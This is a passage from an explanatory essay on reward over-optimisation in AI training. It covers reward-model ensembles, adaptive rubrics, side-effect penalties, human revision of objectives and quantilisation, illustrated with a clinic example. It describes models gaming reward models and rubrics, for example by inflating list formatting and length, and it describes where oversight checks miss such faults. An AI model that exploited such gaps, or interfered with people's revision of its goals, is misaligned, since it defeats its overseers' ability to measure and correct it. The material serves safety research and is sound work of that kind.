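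In one set of tests, a program generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Ensembles improved the true reward by up to about 30% with clean training data and 75% with noisy data, compared with the average for single reward models. As the number of answers grew, the true reward did not decline under the worst-score and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did decline under the mean when the data were noisy.

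In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Stopping it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained each one five times as a reward model, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the researchers selected answers that one model scored highly, the other models scored those answers much lower, especially models from a different pretraining run.

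The table shows how often the selected summary beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward used to select summaries | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge that was not trained on that data also preferred ensembles, but its judgements showed more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning.

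Differences between the aggregation rules were small, and the mean usually did about as well as any other. The choice of ensemble members mattered more. Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all the members shared. When an ensemble provided the reward, the share of a chatbot's answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Because the reward models all scored these changes as improvements, there was no disagreement to penalise.

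Adding more judges eventually stops helping if their errors are positively correlated. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the average of five judges has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is about 0.77, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below about 0.71.

These were small models by the standards of 2026, but the gap between models from the same pretraining run and models from different runs persisted at every size that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. Later methods reduced the computing power that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some of them, including one that gives a single network several output layers. Sharing more of the network saves computing power, but the members may also make more of the same errors.

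In the clinics, an ensemble could catch a fault in one scoring program. It would not help with the new illness if every program had learned from records in which these symptoms meant influenza. The ensemble would reduce random errors but leave the shared ones, which the managers cannot estimate from how much the programs disagree.

### Rubrics that change during training

More recent methods often break one overall judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to mark each answer. For a medical question, the rubric might require a correct diagnosis, a warning about side effects and reliable sources. People can notice omissions in such a list more easily than in a trained reward model.

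But a fixed rubric is still a fixed proxy. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains language models to do research, notes that earlier rubrics do not adapt as the model finds new evidence or behaves in new ways. Rubrics that a language model writes from memory may also omit knowledge that the answer needs. *DR Tulu* therefore revises its rubrics during training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), it adds rules that penalise new ways of cheating as they appear during training.

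*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise the criteria, but keeps the requirements that the original rubric was meant to express. It also compares the training reward with marks from three stronger judges on separate questions, which can show that a weak judge has been too generous. But if the stronger judges use the same rubric, their marks will not show that a criterion is missing.

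*AMARIS* (2026) revises its criteria using a report on each batch of answers and a memory of past evaluations. In principle, the memory could let weak evidence accumulate across batches, much as a CUSUM does, if the reports record the relevant detail. Under the instructions for revision, high scores combined with generic answers are a reason to make the criteria stricter. When learning is going well and the report shows no cheating, however, the instructions include a warning that drastic changes could destabilise training. This is sensible for training, but a fault that the report cannot reveal would produce the same good results.

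*RubricArmor* (2026) identifies a more basic limit, which is that such rubrics adapt only to behaviour the model has already produced. The behaviour must also be common enough to notice. Suppose a program reviews 500 answers before each revision. If a new way of cheating appears in one answer in a thousand, the review has a 61% chance of including no examples. Once it appears in one answer in a hundred, the review will include five on average, so revision works best on faults that have already become more common.

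Making a rubric harder to cheat can also make it narrower. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritises criteria that a program can verify, shows each judge only the material needed for one criterion, and deals reliably with critical violations, such as endless repetition, when combining the marks. These measures leave less room for cheating, but attributes that are hard to verify may receive less attention, and a judge shown only part of an answer is less likely to notice something unexpected elsewhere in it.

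Revising rubrics reduces the harm from known exploits, but reviewers must still find each new fault and correct the rubric before the fault spreads. Revisions also respond mainly to changes in the model's answers. If the world changes while the answers stay the same, as when the new patients receive the usual influenza diagnosis, reviewers need fresh evidence from outside the training process.

### Holding other attributes steady

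Other remedies do not change the list of goals. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on the harm from incomplete proxies, the system can take resources from omitted attributes without limit. Under their first remedy, the system may improve the proxy only in ways that leave every omitted attribute unchanged.

Their content-recommendation example shows the effect. The squares of its four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 17, and the proxy again includes only revenue and engagement quality.

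| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Proxy optimised freely | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Omitted attributes held steady | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |

When the omitted attributes are fixed, every gain in the proxy raises true utility by the same amount. The resulting total is close to the maximum of 20.

The designers do not need to know how much the omitted attributes are worth, but the system needs a way to avoid affecting them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The remedy also addresses only changes that the system causes. In the clinics, it could stop the system from taking staff away from odd cases, but it would not add staff when the illness makes those cases more important.

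Researchers have tried to avoid listing the attributes by penalising large effects of any kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) to compare how likely different states of the world are with and without the agent. The agent then avoids actions that greatly change these probabilities.

Attainable utility preservation, a method that Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, measures side effects by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Its designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not actually pursue. Before each action *a* in situation *s*, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each goal after that action and after doing nothing (∅). The penalty is proportional to the total change:

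Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *Q*ᵢ is the value the agent could attain on auxiliary goal *i*. Suppose the clinics' system can save storage costs by throwing away blood samples. If one auxiliary goal is to confirm old diagnoses, and throwing away the samples reduces its attainable value from 10 to 2, this adds 8 to the total. The penalty could preserve evidence that later shows when the illness began, even though nobody had the illness in mind. If no auxiliary goal depends on the samples, throwing them away adds nothing.

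Penalising a system for its effects on auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing, reduces the damage from its own actions. However, the designers have to choose suitable auxiliary goals, the size of the penalty and a safe definition of "doing nothing". In a clinic, doing nothing can be harmful because it may leave a patient untreated. The penalty also excludes changes that would happen anyway, so an illness that spreads equally whether or not the system acts adds nothing to it.

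### Letting people revise the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy allows the system to affect every attribute, but people regularly replace the proxy or switch the system off. At each review, they choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

The numerator is the utility gained from a small increase in attribute *i*, and the denominator is the amount of the limited resource it uses. In the content-recommendation example, this ratio is 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue, 0.17 for engagement quality and 0.08 for each of the other two attributes. People should therefore put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy for now, because moving resources to them from the other attributes raises total utility.

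That advice eventually stops applying. Suppose the system raises revenue and quality together, and takes equally from diversity and well-being when it runs out of spare resources. The total rises until all four attributes reach 5, then falls if the system continues. The proxy keeps rising throughout, so the people in charge have to check all four attributes to recognise the turning point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the proxy in this way can guarantee improvement, but only if the system meets three conditions. It must not waste resources, because a system that could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain would be safe only if people switched it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their ability to revise its goal. If people combine revision with the first remedy, and repeatedly let the system trade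 the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one, the process converges on the best possible state.

In the clinics, the new illness would greatly raise the sensitivity of time spent on odd cases, and managers would move staff to those cases if they knew this. But the model assumes that people can see the state of every attribute, including the ones the proxy omits, so it assumes they already have the information that early detection has to provide.

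The required speed depends on the illness as well as the system. The weekly number of cases grows 16-fold between reviews if the managers revise their objective every four weeks, and more than 8,000-fold if they revise it every 13 weeks. More frequent reviews take more staff time and make it more likely that chance variation will lead to an unnecessary change.

### Limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue for a firm limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance when optimising a proxy further will start to reduce true utility. This also makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. In the earlier example of 10 staff hours, the proxy keeps rising smoothly as true utility starts to fall.

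Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation without requiring anyone to find the point at which the proxy stops tracking the goal. Designers start from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the decisions doctors normally make, and rank these actions by their proxy scores. The system then chooses at random from the top fraction, *q* (for example, the top 1%), instead of always taking the highest-scoring action.

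No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in ordinary practice, so the expected harm from the system's choices can rise by at most that factor. If one ordinary decision in 100,000 is disastrous, each decision by a system with *q* at 1% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disastrous. A system that always maximised the proxy might make a disastrous decision every time. A larger *q* gives more protection but loses more of the proxy's benefits. Like the penalty on divergence from a base policy, the method relies on knowing that familiar behaviour is reasonably safe.

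A new development can make familiar behaviour unsafe. For example, when a new illness is circulating, sending home patients with influenza-like symptoms can spread it. The guarantee is then relative to a level of harm that nobody has measured yet.

Quantilisation may also reduce the chance of discovery. Suppose doctors order an unusual laboratory test for 2% of patients with influenza-like symptoms, mostly out of curiosity, and each test slightly lowers the score. The other 98% of decisions then rank higher, so a system that chooses from the top 10% never orders the test. It stays within ordinary practice but leaves out the part most likely to identify the new illness.
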